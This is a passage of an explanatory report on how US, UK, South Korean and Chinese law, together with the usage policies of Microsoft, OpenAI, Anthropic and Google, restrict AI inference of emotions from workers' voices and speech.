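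Regulators will also have to decide what counts as an emotional state. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told CalMatters that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with software that scored her empathy (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). If such software infers from her voice how much she cares, it seems to be inferring an emotion, even though a vendor might say that it measures how well she serves patients.

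Even without a ban, federal disability law could help someone like Pillion if a voice condition counts as a disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires reasonable accommodations and restricts tests that screen out disabled people unless the tests are necessary for the job. It also bars medical examinations before a job offer, which could apply to a voice tool that detects signs of depression. In January 2025, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI and disability from its website, but the statute did not change.

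Consumer law addresses what vendors claim. In a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, the Federal Trade Commission warned companies against unsupported claims about accuracy. This is one of the few US rules that directly concerns whether a product works, but it would not stop a vendor from selling an inaccurate product if the vendor disclosed its error rates.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

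The United Kingdom does not ban emotion recognition. Its data protection law resembles the GDPR, and its Equality Act prohibits discrimination and requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. In October 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, warned organisations that emotion analysis might not work yet, or ever, and said it would investigate those that failed to act responsibly.

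The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on making significant decisions without human involvement. Organisations can now automate more of these decisions if they tell the people affected, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to special categories of data, such as health data, but an ordinary emotion score may not fall into one. A British employer could therefore be freer than before to reject applicants automatically, though it would still have to justify processing their voices.

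South Korea regulates the decision more than the technology. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats AI used in hiring as "high-impact" if it significantly affects people's rights, and requires companies to manage risks, explain results and provide human oversight. These requirements could apply to scores based on transcripts as well as those based on tone. Under a separate privacy rule, people can ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in serious cases, refuse it. This would help an applicant rejected by software alone, but would be less helpful if a recruiter had glanced at the score first.

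China's privacy law also lets people refuse significant decisions made only by automated means. But in December 2025 the country's internet regulator proposed rules that would require providers of humanlike companion chatbots to be able to recognise users' emotional states and dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. The rules are meant to protect users from harm, but an inaccurate assessment could miss someone in danger or trigger an unwanted intervention.

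### Rules that companies set themselves

Companies that sell AI can restrict emotion inference even where the law allows it. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of its Azure Face service that inferred emotional states. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers kept access for another year. Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, cited privacy concerns, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and groups.

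The decision concerned faces, but all three reasons for it also apply to voices. Crampton wrote that Microsoft would scrutinise any AI system that claimed to infer emotional states. HireVue removed tone of voice from its assessments, but its stated reason was that tone added little predictive value.

Developers of general AI models have since put restrictions in their terms of use. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid customers to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. The wording closely follows the EU ban, but the rule applies worldwide and does not mention biometric data, so it seems to cover inferences from a transcript of an employee's speech as well as from their tone of voice. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions, also with medical and safety exceptions,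 and is not limited to work or education.

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI targets automated decisions made without human supervision that harm people's rights in areas such as employment and health care. The policy does not rule out Google's own Affective Dialog feature, because a voice model can adjust its reply to a frustrated user without reporting a score to an employer. But a deployer that keeps the conversations could analyse them later with another tool.

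Usage policies can be enforced much faster than laws because a provider can close a customer's account. But the provider first has to notice the violation, and a request to "rate this agent's customer service" may not reveal that the rating depends on how cheerful the agent sounded. The people whose voices are scored usually have no contract with the provider and may not know which model their employer uses, so it is hard for them to complain.

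An employer can also avoid these policies by running an open model, such as Qwen2-Audio, on its own computers. Where the law allows emotion scoring, an employer that loses access to a commercial model can switch to an open one, which may be less accurate and which no provider monitors.
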